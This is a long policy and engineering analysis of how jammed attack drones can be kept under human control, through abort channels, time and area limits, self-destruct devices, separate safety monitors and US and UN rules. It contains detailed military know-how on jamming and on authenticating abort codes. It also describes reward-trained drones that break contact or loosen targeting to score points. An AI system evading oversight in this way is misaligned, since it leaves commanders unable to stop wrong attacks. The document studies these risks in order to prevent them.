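The drones that strayed into Finland and the Baltic states in 2026 show a gap in all these rules. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones sent to attack Russian ports came down in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia within about 48 hours in March. One hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 km from the port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night. WTOP News' *Europe faces stray Ukrainian drones as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026) reports that other drones struck empty fuel tanks in Latvia, and that the Latvian government collapsed in May over the incursions. Cyprus Mail's *NATO jets scrambled as drone alerts sweep Baltic states* (2026) reports four more drones across the region on one November night, and debris from a NATO missile on the ground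 in Lithuania.

Few of the Ukrainian drones sent to attack Russia strayed into Estonia. Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, counted 39 in Estonian airspace in 2026, most of them for a few minutes. Six came down in Estonia, including one that a NATO jet destroyed. ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying that thousands had attacked Russian targets nearby. Even if that means only 2,000, the 39 were less than 2 per cent of them.

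People disagree about why the drones went off course. After a NATO jet shot one down over Estonia in May, a Ukrainian spokesperson said that Russia "continues to redirect Ukrainian drones into the Baltics" (Japan Today, *Ukrainian drone shot down by NATO jet over Estonia*). Jaak Tarien, a former commander of Estonia's air force, doubts that Russia can steer the drones and thinks they wander on their own after Russia disrupts them (ERR News, *Former Air Force chief*). Herem adds that somebody may have made a mistake in a drone's settings. Only Finland has published the result of a criminal investigation, which found that strong jamming of satellite navigation, combined with the weather, pushed the four drones that entered its airspace off course (The Straits Times, *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*).

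According to the Finnish finding, the jamming that mattered disrupted the drones' navigation. Long-range drones that follow stored waypoints may have no operator link for most of the flight, so a lost-link rule would either never apply or apply all the time. They need a separate rule for when they lose track of their position. Jamming produces a receiver fault that can trigger this rule, but spoofing gives the software no such warning.

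### A channel for the abort alone

An operator who wants to call off an attack has very little to transmit. Live video may take 2 million bits a second, whereas an abort can go through at 20. What a receiver needs in order to read a bit is enough energy in that bit compared with the noise, and

energy per bit = transmitter power ÷ bits per second

A transmitter sending 20 bits a second puts 100,000 times more energy into each bit than the same transmitter sending 2 million bits a second. The slow signal has to hop between frequencies, or spread over a wide band, in a pattern the enemy doesn't know. Otherwise the jammer can concentrate all its noise on a narrow channel and cancel most of the advantage.

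How near can the drone get to a jammer before each signal fails? Put the operator 11 km from the jammer, with the drone on the line between them, as in the earlier example. Assume that all the signals spread over a band 20 MHz wide and that a receiver needs ten times more energy in each bit than there is noise per hertz. A signal can then bear noise up to this multiple of its own strength:

tolerable noise = bandwidth ÷ (10 × bits per second)

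The bit rates, powers and distances in the table are illustrative.

| Signal | Bits per second | Tolerable noise | Fails this far from an equal jammer | Fails this far from a jammer 100 times stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video to the operator | 2,000,000 | 1 × signal | Works all the way | 9.9 km |
| Steering commands to the drone | 10,000 | 200 × signal | 730 m | 4.6 km |
| Abort to the drone | 20 | 100,000 × signal | 35 m | 340 m |

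The abort link resists jamming well even though its receiver is on the drone and therefore close to the jammer. At 100 km/h, the strong jammer blocks steering for the last 2 minutes 44 seconds of the flight and the abort for only the last 12 seconds. Real receivers do worse, because a powerful jammer nearby can overload the amplifier before the signal reaches any decoding software, and hopping radios take time to synchronise. But even if these problems cut the abort link's resistance to jamming by a factor of ten, it would still be far harder to jam than the steering link.

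The right-hand column also shows the limit of the idea. The operator loses the picture when the drone is 9.9 km from the jammer, but can still abort the attack until the drone is 340 m away. For almost six minutes, the operator must decide without the picture whether to abort.

At 20 bits a second, even a small still picture of 5 kilobytes, or 40,000 bits, would take 33 minutes to send. The operator therefore has to learn about a change at the target from another source, perhaps a reconnaissance drone circling outside the jammed zone, soldiers who can see the road, or staff at a headquarters who have just found out what the building is.

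Where no such source exists, a better abort channel may save very few people. In the earlier example of 1,000 loitering munitions, operators stopped 33 of the 182 attacks in which the target's status changed. If the channel worked 90 per cent of the time but operators had no picture, and so noticed only 10 per cent of the changes, they would stop 16.

The channel is most useful for aborts prompted by information that doesn't come from the drone's camera, such as news of a ceasefire, a warning that friendly troops have moved into the area, or a report that a school has opened in the building. In these cases, one order also has to reach many drones at once.

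### Proving that an abort is genuine

If a drone accepts abort commands without authenticating them, the enemy will send false ones. A false abort kills nobody directly, but the enemy could protect all its tanks by fitting each with a cheap transmitter. The army operating the drones would probably soon respond by switching off their abort receivers.

The usual method is to load the drone and the control station with the same secret key before launch. The station runs the order and the key through a mathematical function and sends the resulting code with the order. The drone does the same calculation and obeys only if the codes agree. Someone without the key has to guess the code, and a 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values.

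An enemy can also record a genuine abort and play it back later, which engineers call a replay attack. The recording carries a valid code, so checking the code alone won't stop it. The standard remedy is to number the messages, include the number when calculating the code, and have the drone reject any message whose number isn't higher than the last one it accepted. A timestamp can also work, but it needs a clock that the enemy can't disturb. Giving each drone its own key stops an abort recorded for one drone from working on another.

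All this adds bits, and on a slow channel bits take time.

| Message at 20 bits a second | Length | Time to send | Distance flown at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare order | 8 bits | 0.4 s | 11 m |
| Order, 16-bit number, 32-bit code | 56 bits | 2.8 s | 78 m |
| Order, 16-bit number, 128-bit code | 152 bits | 7.6 s | 211 m |

Banks and web browsers use long codes because an attacker may try billions of guesses. A drone that takes 2.8 seconds to receive a message can receive only about 430 guesses in 20 minutes, so the enemy has roughly a one in 10 million chance of guessing the 32-bit code. The short code is therefore the better choice here. However, the 2.8 seconds moves the last useful point for an abort from 170 metres before the target, in the earlier example that ignored transmission time, to about 245 metres.

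Keys also create practical problems that calculations leave out. Somebody has to load them, record which drone has which, and hand them over when another crew takes control. A crew that mixes up two keys can't abort either attack. The enemy also recovers drones, sometimes with their software unencrypted, like the one at Zaporizhzhia. If all of a brigade's drones shared one abort key, the enemy could read it from one such wreck and stop them all.

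Authentication does nothing against plain jamming. It tells the drone whether an order is real, once the order has arrived.

### Limits set before launch

Some limits work without sending the drone a message. Before takeoff, a unit can set how long the drone may attack, where, against what and how many times.

A time limit is the simplest safeguard to build and the hardest to interfere with, provided the drone keeps its own time. Mediafax's *Rusia a găsit o modalitate de a direcționa dronele către Europa* ("Russia has found a way to direct drones towards Europe"), a summary of reporting by The Telegraph, quotes Ramsey Faragher, the head of the Royal Institute of Navigation. He says that Russia broadcasts false satellite time, wrong by years or decades, which can crash a drone's computer. A drone that relied on satellite time for its deadline might disarm at once or never. An onboard clock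 avoids that risk, and even a cheap quartz one that is wrong by 50 parts per million gains or loses only about 1.6 seconds in nine hours.

A short search limit also makes the target's status less likely to change during the search. For the van on a public road in the earlier example, cutting the search from 20 minutes to two lowers that risk from 18 per cent to 2 per cent. However, the drone will miss any target that appears after the two minutes are up.

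A deadline can make a drone trained with rewards less selective as time runs out. Early in a search, the drone may pass over a doubtful vehicle because a better match might appear. In the last few seconds, no better match will appear, and if its training didn't penalize wrong strikes, attacking any vehicle scores at least as well as attacking none. Designers can avoid this by requiring the same closeness of match for an attack throughout the search.

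An area limit depends on the drone's estimate of its position. According to Mediafax, false signals make Ukrainian drones place themselves much deeper inside Russia than they are, so they turn west and cross into NATO airspace. Such a drone could be over Estonia with its warhead still armed, because its software would compute a position well inside the permitted area.

Drones can navigate without satellites. The oldest method is to add up the aircraft's measured movements, but the errors add up too. Some of Ukraine's Baltic targets lie about 1,000 km from its territory. If the error is 5 per cent of the distance flown (an invented figure), it reaches 50 km over that distance, and the drone cannot reliably tell Ust-Luga from Auvere. It could stay 50 km from the border to allow for the error, but then it could not attack Ust-Luga.

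Navigating by camera, as Ukraine's long-range drones do, reduces the error. Russia's Gerans now do this too, using Google map imagery, according to *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026). Armies want camera navigation so that drones can reach their targets despite jamming, but it would also make an area limit much more reliable. It can fail over open water or fresh snow and in fog, which is a problem in the Gulf of Finland. The best protection is probably for the drone to compare its position estimates from satellite, camera and motion sensors, and to disarm the warhead if they differ by more than their usual errors.

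A drone can apply a limit on target type without knowing its position or the time. The limit's accuracy depends on the recognition software, but adding a limit on area can improve it a great deal. In the invented example from the last section, over half the vehicles that the software flagged were civilian, because only 50 of the 1,000 on the road were military. On a stretch of road that civilians have mostly left, where 50 of 100 vehicles are military, the same software would flag 45 military vehicles and two or three civilian ones, so about 5 per cent of its choices would be wrong.

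A drone that explodes on impact can attack only once, but a bomber drone or a group of drones can attack several times, so its operators need to set a limit. If ten drones are allowed three attacks in total, they have to signal one another when they strike, and a jammer can block those signals too. The safe arrangement is to choose, before launch, three drones that have permission to attack and use the other seven as scouts or reserves. However, those three may find nothing while a drone without permission flies over a tank.

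### How often self-destruct devices fail

When a limit runs out, the drone has to become harmless. Four out of four boats destroyed themselves in the Black Sea, but four successes are weak evidence that the mechanism is reliable. A device that fails 30 per cent of the time would still work four times in a row about a quarter of the time.

Much larger numbers are available for older munitions. The M85 is an Israeli-designed bomblet that artillery shells scatter by the dozen, and one version has a backup fuse that should destroy it if it does not explode on landing. Tests had suggested that only about 1 per cent would remain dangerous. *M85: An Analysis of Reliability*, by Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern (2007), examined strike sites from the 2006 war in Lebanon and put the failure rate there at up to about 10 per cent. The bomblets in Lebanon fell among slopes, soft soil and trees,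 while tests tend to use flat, hard ground and munitions fresh from storage.

Those two rates mean either 10 or 100 live warheads on the ground for every 1,000 drones that miss or stray.

The 1996 version of the UN protocol on landmines allows for such failures. Up to 10 per cent of mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, but each mine must also have a backup that makes it inoperable, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If 10 per cent survive the first device, the backup may fail in only 1 per cent of those. A common backup is a battery that runs flat, which has the advantage that nothing has to trigger it.

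Drones could use the same principle. If the warhead needs electrical power to fire, and a small resistor drains any charge left in the firing circuit, a drone lying in a field will become much safer by itself within minutes, though it will still contain explosive. This doesn't help with a purely mechanical fuse, which a branch or a boot can set off long after the battery is flat.

The multiplication also assumes that the two devices fail for unrelated reasons. A hard crash that tears out the wiring may disable both the self-destruct charge and the circuit that drains the fuse.

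Disarming a weapon is safer for people nearby than blowing it up. If the boat in Constanța had made its warhead inert, nobody would have had to evacuate a harbour in a hurry, although Romania would have been left with a boat full of explosives. Armies worry more about the enemy recovering the electronics, which may be why they choose to blow the weapon up.

### A separate safety circuit

Limits written into the same program that flies the drone can fail with that program. A bug may skip the check, or training may have produced a policy that gets around it. Engineers can instead put the limits in a second, much simpler computer with its own clock and abort receiver. The warhead can't fire without a signal from this computer. The learned policy can send a request to arm the warhead, but the wiring gives it no way to change the second computer's memory.

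Aviation has used monitors of this kind for years. American F-16s carry a system called Auto GCAS, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up. This is its only manoeuvre, and it uses no information about the mission. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

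Engineers can prove guarantees about a monitor because it is simple. It may have only a few dozen states, all of which they can check, whereas a neural network may have millions of learned numbers and nobody can test it on every image it might meet. Engineers can prove, for example, that the warhead cannot fire after the deadline or once a valid abort has arrived. These guarantees hold however badly the policy behaves, as long as the hardware works and the monitor's inputs are right.

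The condition about inputs is hard to meet. If the monitor takes its position from the same navigation system as the policy, a spoofed signal gives both a false position. If the airframe blocks the monitor's only receiver during a dive, an abort command may never arrive. Disarming the warhead also doesn't stop the aircraft. A 2 kg drone at 100 km/h carries about 770 joules, enough to injure someone badly, so the monitor should also be able to make the drone pull up.

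A monitor can confirm that somebody approved the target 40 seconds ago and that the drone is still inside its area, but it cannot evaluate the reasons for the attack. It cannot check whether a bus still carries soldiers, whether a man with his hands up is surrendering, or whether the harm to people nearby has become excessive. Engineers could add a recognition model for some of these checks, but the monitor would then contain the kind of software it was supposed to guard against.

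Crews also have reason to dislike the monitor. If faults make it disarm 2 per cent of good attacks, a unit loses those hits and, under Ukraine's scheme, the points for them. A soldier with a soldering iron can bypass the circuit in a few minutes, though manufacturers can make this harder by sealing the warhead and monitor together.

### How the options compare

| Option | Works without the link | Works without satellite navigation | Main cost | What it cannot prevent |
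|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Yes | Only with another way to navigate | The attack | A flight to a false home |
| Loiter | Yes | Roughly | Battery, exposure to fire | Jamming that outlasts the battery |
| Land | Yes | Yes | The drone | A live warhead on the ground |
| Self-destruct on a timer | Yes | Yes | The drone | An explosion in the wrong place |
| Finish an approved target | Yes | Yes | The chance to abort | Harm from a change after approval |
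| Go on searching | Yes | Depends on the search | Human choice of target | A wrong choice by the software |
| Low-rate abort with a code | Needs a faint link | Yes | A few seconds, care of keys | Harm that no operator notices |
| Time limit | Yes | Yes, with its own clock | Late targets | Mistakes before the deadline |
| Area limit | Yes | Only with another way to navigate | Targets near the edge | Errors in the drone's position |
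| Target-type limit | Yes | Yes | Other targets | Attacks on lookalikes |
| Limit on number of attacks | Yes | Yes | Unused drones | A wrong first attack |
| Separate safety circuit | Yes | Yes, except for area limits | Some good attacks | A permitted attack that is wrong |

Several of these methods are weak alone but strong when combined. For example, suppose an operator has approved a truck as an FPV drone's target. The operator's station sends a short coded signal over the low-rate channel every few seconds, and the safety circuit disarms the warhead after 30 seconds without one. In the earlier calculation, a jammer 100 times as strong as the operator's transmitter blocked that channel for only the last 12 seconds, so the attack would still succeed. To disarm the drone, the enemy would have to block the channel from about 830 metres out, which takes a jammer roughly 670 times as strong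 as the transmitter. A generator-powered jammer might reach that strength, but a portable one would have difficulty.

This arrangement also removes the incentive to avoid contact that a reward for hits can create. In the example of Hamilton's drone, an unreachable drone averaged 10 points and a reachable one 7. When the simulator includes the safety circuit, a drone that stays out of contact for longer than 30 seconds cannot explode and scores 0. A drone can still gain by breaking contact just before the end, but the period in which the attack can't be called off then lasts at most 30 seconds, about as long as an artillery shell is in the air.

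## Military doctrine on human control when the link is lost

Engineers can build a drone that disarms itself after 30 seconds without contact, but an army decides whether its drones must work that way. The most detailed public rules are in US Directive 3000.09, whose original version had a clause on what a weapon may do when communications fail.

### The lost-communications clause of 2012

The first edition of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) let the armed forces field semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, through the ordinary approval process. If such a weapon was on an unmanned platform and communications were degraded or lost, it was not allowed to "autonomously select and engage" targets that an authorised human operator had not previously selected.

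The condition allowed terminal guidance because the operator had picked the target before the link failed. Designers could also make the drone return, circle, land or destroy itself. The only lost-link behavior the condition prohibited was continuing to search and attacking whatever the drone found.

The clause was part of a list of weapons that could skip an extra review by senior officials. The directive's next paragraph required that review for weapons not on the list. The clause therefore did not ban drones that choose new targets after losing their link, because a service that wanted one could still ask for approval.

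The current edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits the clause. Copies saved from the directive's official web address may still contain it, because some are the 2012 edition with administrative changes from May 2017. Michael Horowitz, who led the rewrite, told reporters at its release that it was "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense. That is mostly right for lost links, since other parts of the new text have much the same effect as the clause.

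### What the 2023 text puts in its place

A semi-autonomous weapon is now exempt from the senior review only if it has no mode in which its users intend it to act as an autonomous weapon. A drone that lets the operator choose targets while the link works, but picks its own when the link fails, has such a mode, so it needs senior approval even if crews rarely use that mode.

However, the word "intended" leaves a gap. The 2012 clause concerned what the weapon would do without communications, while the 2023 exemption depends on what people intend it to do. A jammed drone that loses track of its target truck and locks on to a different one could keep its exemption because nobody intended it to select a target, even though the old clause required designers to prevent that behaviour. People already disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) warns in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous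 Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and a test based on intention won't make agreement easier.

The new text also includes jamming in its definition of failure, alongside communications degradation, spoofing, coding errors and human mistakes. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, and testers must try the weapon against realistic enemy countermeasures. The directive defines "minimise" as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, but gives no figure for what is acceptable.

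The provision of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 that comes closest to a lost-link rule limits the time and area of an engagement. The 2012 edition required a weapon to complete its engagement within a timeframe consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. The 2023 edition adds a geographic area and other operational constraints. A weapon that can't stay within these limits must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. If a jammer has cut the link, the weapon can't get that input, so it must end the engagement.

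Losing the link does not trigger this provision. If a commander approves a 20-minute search and the link fails after two minutes, the drone may keep searching for the other 18. The directive also sets no maximum time or area, so a nine-hour search over a whole province could satisfy the wording if the commander intended it and the reviewers accepted it.

By definition, an operator-supervised autonomous weapon lets its operator stop an engagement "including in the event of a weapon system failure". Since jamming counts as a failure, a weapon that can't receive a stop order under jamming hardly fits the definition. The definition matters because supervised weapons are exempt from the senior review when they defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. The 2023 edition extends the exemption to weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. A drone that guards other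 drones will usually depend on radio, whereas a ship's gun can be connected to its operator by cable.

### Judgment without a human in the loop

Both editions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the glossary does not define an appropriate level.

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says the phrase means that a person makes an informed decision before force is used. The directive does not contain the words "human in the loop", which he says his office left out on purpose. His example is a future air-to-air missile in an area without communications. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then finds a target with its own image-recognition software. Nobody can overrule it after launch. In his view both people have exercised judgment, so the directive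 does not require an abort command.

He avoids the term "loop" because it implies continuous supervision, which many existing guided weapons don't have either. The US government has opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" for the same reason. Horowitz would stop talking about loops altogether, and he complains that even senior defence officials cite a requirement that doesn't exist.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". It also describes an unpublished targeting doctrine, approved that April, which foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. The official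 was describing current practice, which the Pentagon can change without violating the directive.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty requiring meaningful human control, objects that the American standard is vague and that officials can waive the review. Horowitz reasonably replies to the first objection that a ship's defensive gun and an autonomous tank need different amounts of supervision. But because a hand-flown drone and a missile that cannot be recalled can both meet the standard, it gives little help to a commander who expects jamming and has to choose between them.

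The standard could have some force in the senior review. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon stays within its limits of time and area, that its targeting logic accounts for risks to anyone who isn't a target, and that operators have clear procedures for switching functions off. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires a new review.

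In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. The 2012 edition excluded the legal review from such waivers. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, but a separate paragraph, which the waiver doesn't cover, still requires the services to legally review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. A provision recorded by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policy documents, requires the defense secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver and explain the reasons for it.

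### The rules applied to three jammed drones

| When the link fails | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| After an operator has chosen the target | The drone may finish the attack | The same, within limits of time and area |
| Before anyone has chosen a target | The drone may not choose one, unless senior officials have approved such a design | A drone designed to choose one is autonomous and normally needs senior approval |
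| After the operator has sent an abort that never arrives | No specific rule | No specific rule, but jamming counts as a failure |

The 2023 directive is hard to apply when a lost link blocks an abort command. It defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". An operator who has just tried to abort a strike on a truck no longer intends to hit it. If the operator's intentions at impact count, the strike is an unintended engagement, and the designers should have reduced the chance of it to an acceptable level. If the intentions at launch count, the drone is doing what its users wanted.

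The directive doesn't make clear whether operators must exercise judgment only at launch or also afterwards. Horowitz's missile example suggests that only launch matters, at least for weapons that nobody can call back. The second reading makes more sense for a drone with an abort function, since the army must have fitted it so that operators could change their minds. Under either reading, the directive doesn't require a drone to treat a lost link as an abort command.

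### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new edition of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required a review every year after that. (The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).) CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls this the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The annual review is new, but the 2012 edition already required the department to reissue, cancel or recertify it within five years.

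The Pentagon may have updated the directive, but no new text was easy to find in early October 2026. It is also expanding the forces that the directive governs. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September.

The memorandum mostly aims to speed up the military's use of AI, but one of its definitions could affect jammed weapons. It requires national security agencies to adopt only AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. The updated directive has to be consistent with that policy. A drone that nobody can watch or correct after launch would have trouble meeting a strict reading of the definition. The Pentagon would probably choose a looser reading, which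 would fit Horowitz's view, that the military keeps control by fixing the software between missions.

The memorandum followed a dispute over who may set limits on such weapons. The Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic wanted a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models were not reliable enough for such weapons. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. Trump then tried to stop federal agencies from using Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. According to the memorandum, no company should be able to disable these systems or prevent their use,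 because soldiers depend on them. A headline in C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that an appeals court has upheld the blacklisting. Anthropic could not have relied on Directive 3000.09 for the limit it wanted on autonomous weapons, because the directive does not prohibit any type of them.

### What other armies have published

Britain's position is close to the American one. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Humans can be involved by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. A drone that loses its link but stays inside those limits could therefore comply with the policy.

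Israel has used similar language about human judgment in its statements to the United Nations. The Israeli-made Harpy finds and attacks radars by itself, while the makers of the related Harop advertise that an operator can call off the attack. These product descriptions don't show what Israeli units must do when the link to a Harop fails.

China has come closest to including recall in a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. A paper it submitted to the UN experts in 2018 lists the impossibility of termination among their features, meaning that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. But the definition also requires other features, including the ability to evolve through learning. Few weapons would have all of them, and a drone with a working abort function would probably fall outside the definition even when jamming blocks the abort command. Russia has argued that each state should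 decide for itself what form human control takes.

Ukraine has the most experience with jammed drones but apparently no public doctrine on them. In practice, its crews let drones that have locked on to a target finish their attacks. None of these five countries' published positions seems to include an equivalent of the American clause of 2012.

### Is control at launch enough?

Commanders have good reason to make the important decisions before launch. At headquarters they have time, intelligence reports and legal advice, whereas a pilot in the last seconds of an attack has a broken video feed. Commanders can pick an area with few civilians, set a deadline and take responsibility for the result. Horowitz adds that American forces in the Indo-Pacific may have to fight without reliable communications, so a rule requiring constant contact could leave them without usable weapons.

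He also points to the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. Normally a person controls it directly. When more missiles or aircraft approach than a person can track, the operator switches it to automatic. The operator decides that the situation calls for automatic fire but doesn't approve each shot.

The Phalanx defends its own ship against incoming objects, and its operator can see when the attack is over. A commander who sends a drone to hunt vehicles along a road has none of those advantages. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons are easier to justify the "cleaner" the battlefield is. He expects an autonomous tank to need a lot of human oversight because it could meet so many kinds of targets and circumstances. Small attack drones fight over the same ground as tanks, so even by his standard, human control at launch is a weaker safeguard for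 a drone searching a road than for a missile fired at bombers.

### When a person approves without checking

Control in flight is better only if the operator has time to think. Approving a target before the drone reaches the jammed zone protects the decision from jamming but can leave less time to make it. CSIS gives a lock-on range of 1 km in typical combat conditions and a jammed zone of 300 metres for portable jammers. At 100 km/h, a drone covers the 700 metres between lock-on and the jammed zone in about 25 seconds, and the operator has to approve the target in that time. If one operator handled ten drones arriving together, a hypothetical number, each decision would get 2.5 seconds.

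Human operators have approved disastrous attacks even when they had some time to decide. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later examined the Patriot's performance in the Iraq War and found that the system was largely automatic and that operators had learned in training to trust the software.

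Psychologists call this kind of undue trust automation bias. Linda Skitka and two colleagues tested it in a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid, and others had only the instruments. Those with the aid missed events it did not flag, and they did worse on the monitoring task than those without it. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice even though accurate instruments contradicted it.

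A little knowledge of AI may make over-reliance on it worse. In a 2024 study by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Over-reliance appeared among those who knew somewhat more and levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not apply to drone crews, but it is a reason to doubt that a short course on a new weapon is enough to prevent over-reliance.

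Israeli intelligence officers anonymously told +972 Magazine in 2024 that early in the Gaza war they often spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a militant, although they knew it was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military disputed this, saying that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, a person approved every strike but did very little to check the system's output.

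More human involvement doesn't always prevent mistakes. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The ship's computers had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, and the crew would have done better to rely on that data.

If operators approve whatever the software proposes, requiring their permission gives the same results as onboard target selection, except that a person can be blamed. Doctrine could guard against this by limiting how many drones one operator handles, or by staggering the drones' arrival so that the operator has a minimum time for each decision. Directive 3000.09 requires trained operators and a display they can readily understand, but it doesn't limit the number of drones per operator or set a minimum decision time.

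## International talks on weapons that cannot be recalled

Governments have looked for a common rule on autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can hold up a decision. Their group of governmental experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapons for about ten years, including whether somebody must be able to stop such a weapon after launch.

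### China's termination criterion

In a 2018 paper, China listed five features of the weapons it thought an agreement should cover. One is that they cannot be stopped. They are also lethal, act without human control for the whole task, kill regardless of circumstances or target, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

Russia's later V2U drones, which reportedly had no link at all, come closer to this definition than a jammed drone with a receiver does. To meet it, they would also need the other four features. An army could avoid the definition by fitting a receiver that it expected the enemy to jam.

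In a second paper, in 2022, China called weapons with all five features unacceptable and described acceptable weapons as those that people control and can suspend at any time. Many drones fit neither description. For example, a drone that doesn't learn in flight lacks one of the five features, so it falls outside the unacceptable category, but it also falls outside the acceptable one once a jammer has cut its link, because nobody can then suspend it.

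### What "and/or" permits

In its draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS listed measures states should take to ensure human judgement and control. One is to make sure that the weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

With "and/or", an army can choose either safeguard. With "and", it would need both.

| What the weapon has | Meets "and/or" | Would meet "and" | What it does under jamming |
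|---|---|---|---|
| A radio stop command only | Yes | No | Carries on until it attacks or its power runs out |
| A timer only | Yes | No | Carries on until the timer runs out |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Carries on until the timer runs out |
| Neither | No | No | Carries on until it attacks or its power runs out |

The weapon in the top row formally complies with the draft, yet jamming removes its only safeguard. The words "in a timely manner" could be read to close this gap, because a stop command that can't arrive is hardly timely. On that reading, an army that expects jamming can't rely on a radio command alone. This is the better reading, but the draft doesn't mention jamming, and a government that preferred a looser one could say that its weapon can be deactivated whenever the link works.

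A timer satisfies the clause however long it runs, so a drone that could search for targets for nine hours before switching itself off would pass. A mechanism that destroys the drone only after it has missed would also pass, as would the timer that blew up the uncrewed boat in Constanța harbour. The CCW's own landmine protocol is much more exact, with deadlines in days and maximum failure rates.

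Some of the draft's other measures would restrain a jammed drone more. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also ensure that the weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. If an army launches a drone against radars and then loses contact with it, the drone would not be allowed to start attacking trucks, because nobody could authorise the change.

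### The argument in September 2026

Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the experts on 1 September, lists the measures in paragraph 36 of the July 2026 draft final report: a responsible chain of command, operational limits, human control of any change to targets or mission, and "the ability to deactivate or neutralize" the weapon.

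During the final session, the chair proposed splitting paragraph 36 into three. The most revealing debate on these paragraphs is in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. Such transcripts contain errors and are not official records.

Ireland wanted the text to require that people "retain the capacity to give effect to" their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which it said contradicts the idea of autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Finland added that with every weapon there is a point after which no person can abort the attack, but that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence can still abort at any point.

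Finland is right about the last moments of a dive, but onboard software can abort an attack only in response to changes it can recognise.

Norway denied that Ireland's wording required constant control. It said that if the law calls for a new judgment, people must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon at that time. It worried that under the chair's version, a decision made before activation would always be enough, even though the law also requires reassessment when circumstances change.

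Pakistan distinguished between care, a standard of conduct, and capacity, an ability to act. Under a rule that requires only care, a commander who acted diligently has done enough, whatever the weapon could do. For example, a commander who studies a road for an hour and then sends a drone into heavy jamming has taken care, but has no capacity to stop the attack if a bus arrives.

An operator can have the capacity to stop a drone without an unbroken radio link, though. If the drone disarms itself after 30 seconds without contact, a decision to stop it takes effect within half a minute even if the order never arrives. This answers much of Singapore's objection for a drone searching a road, but not for air defence.

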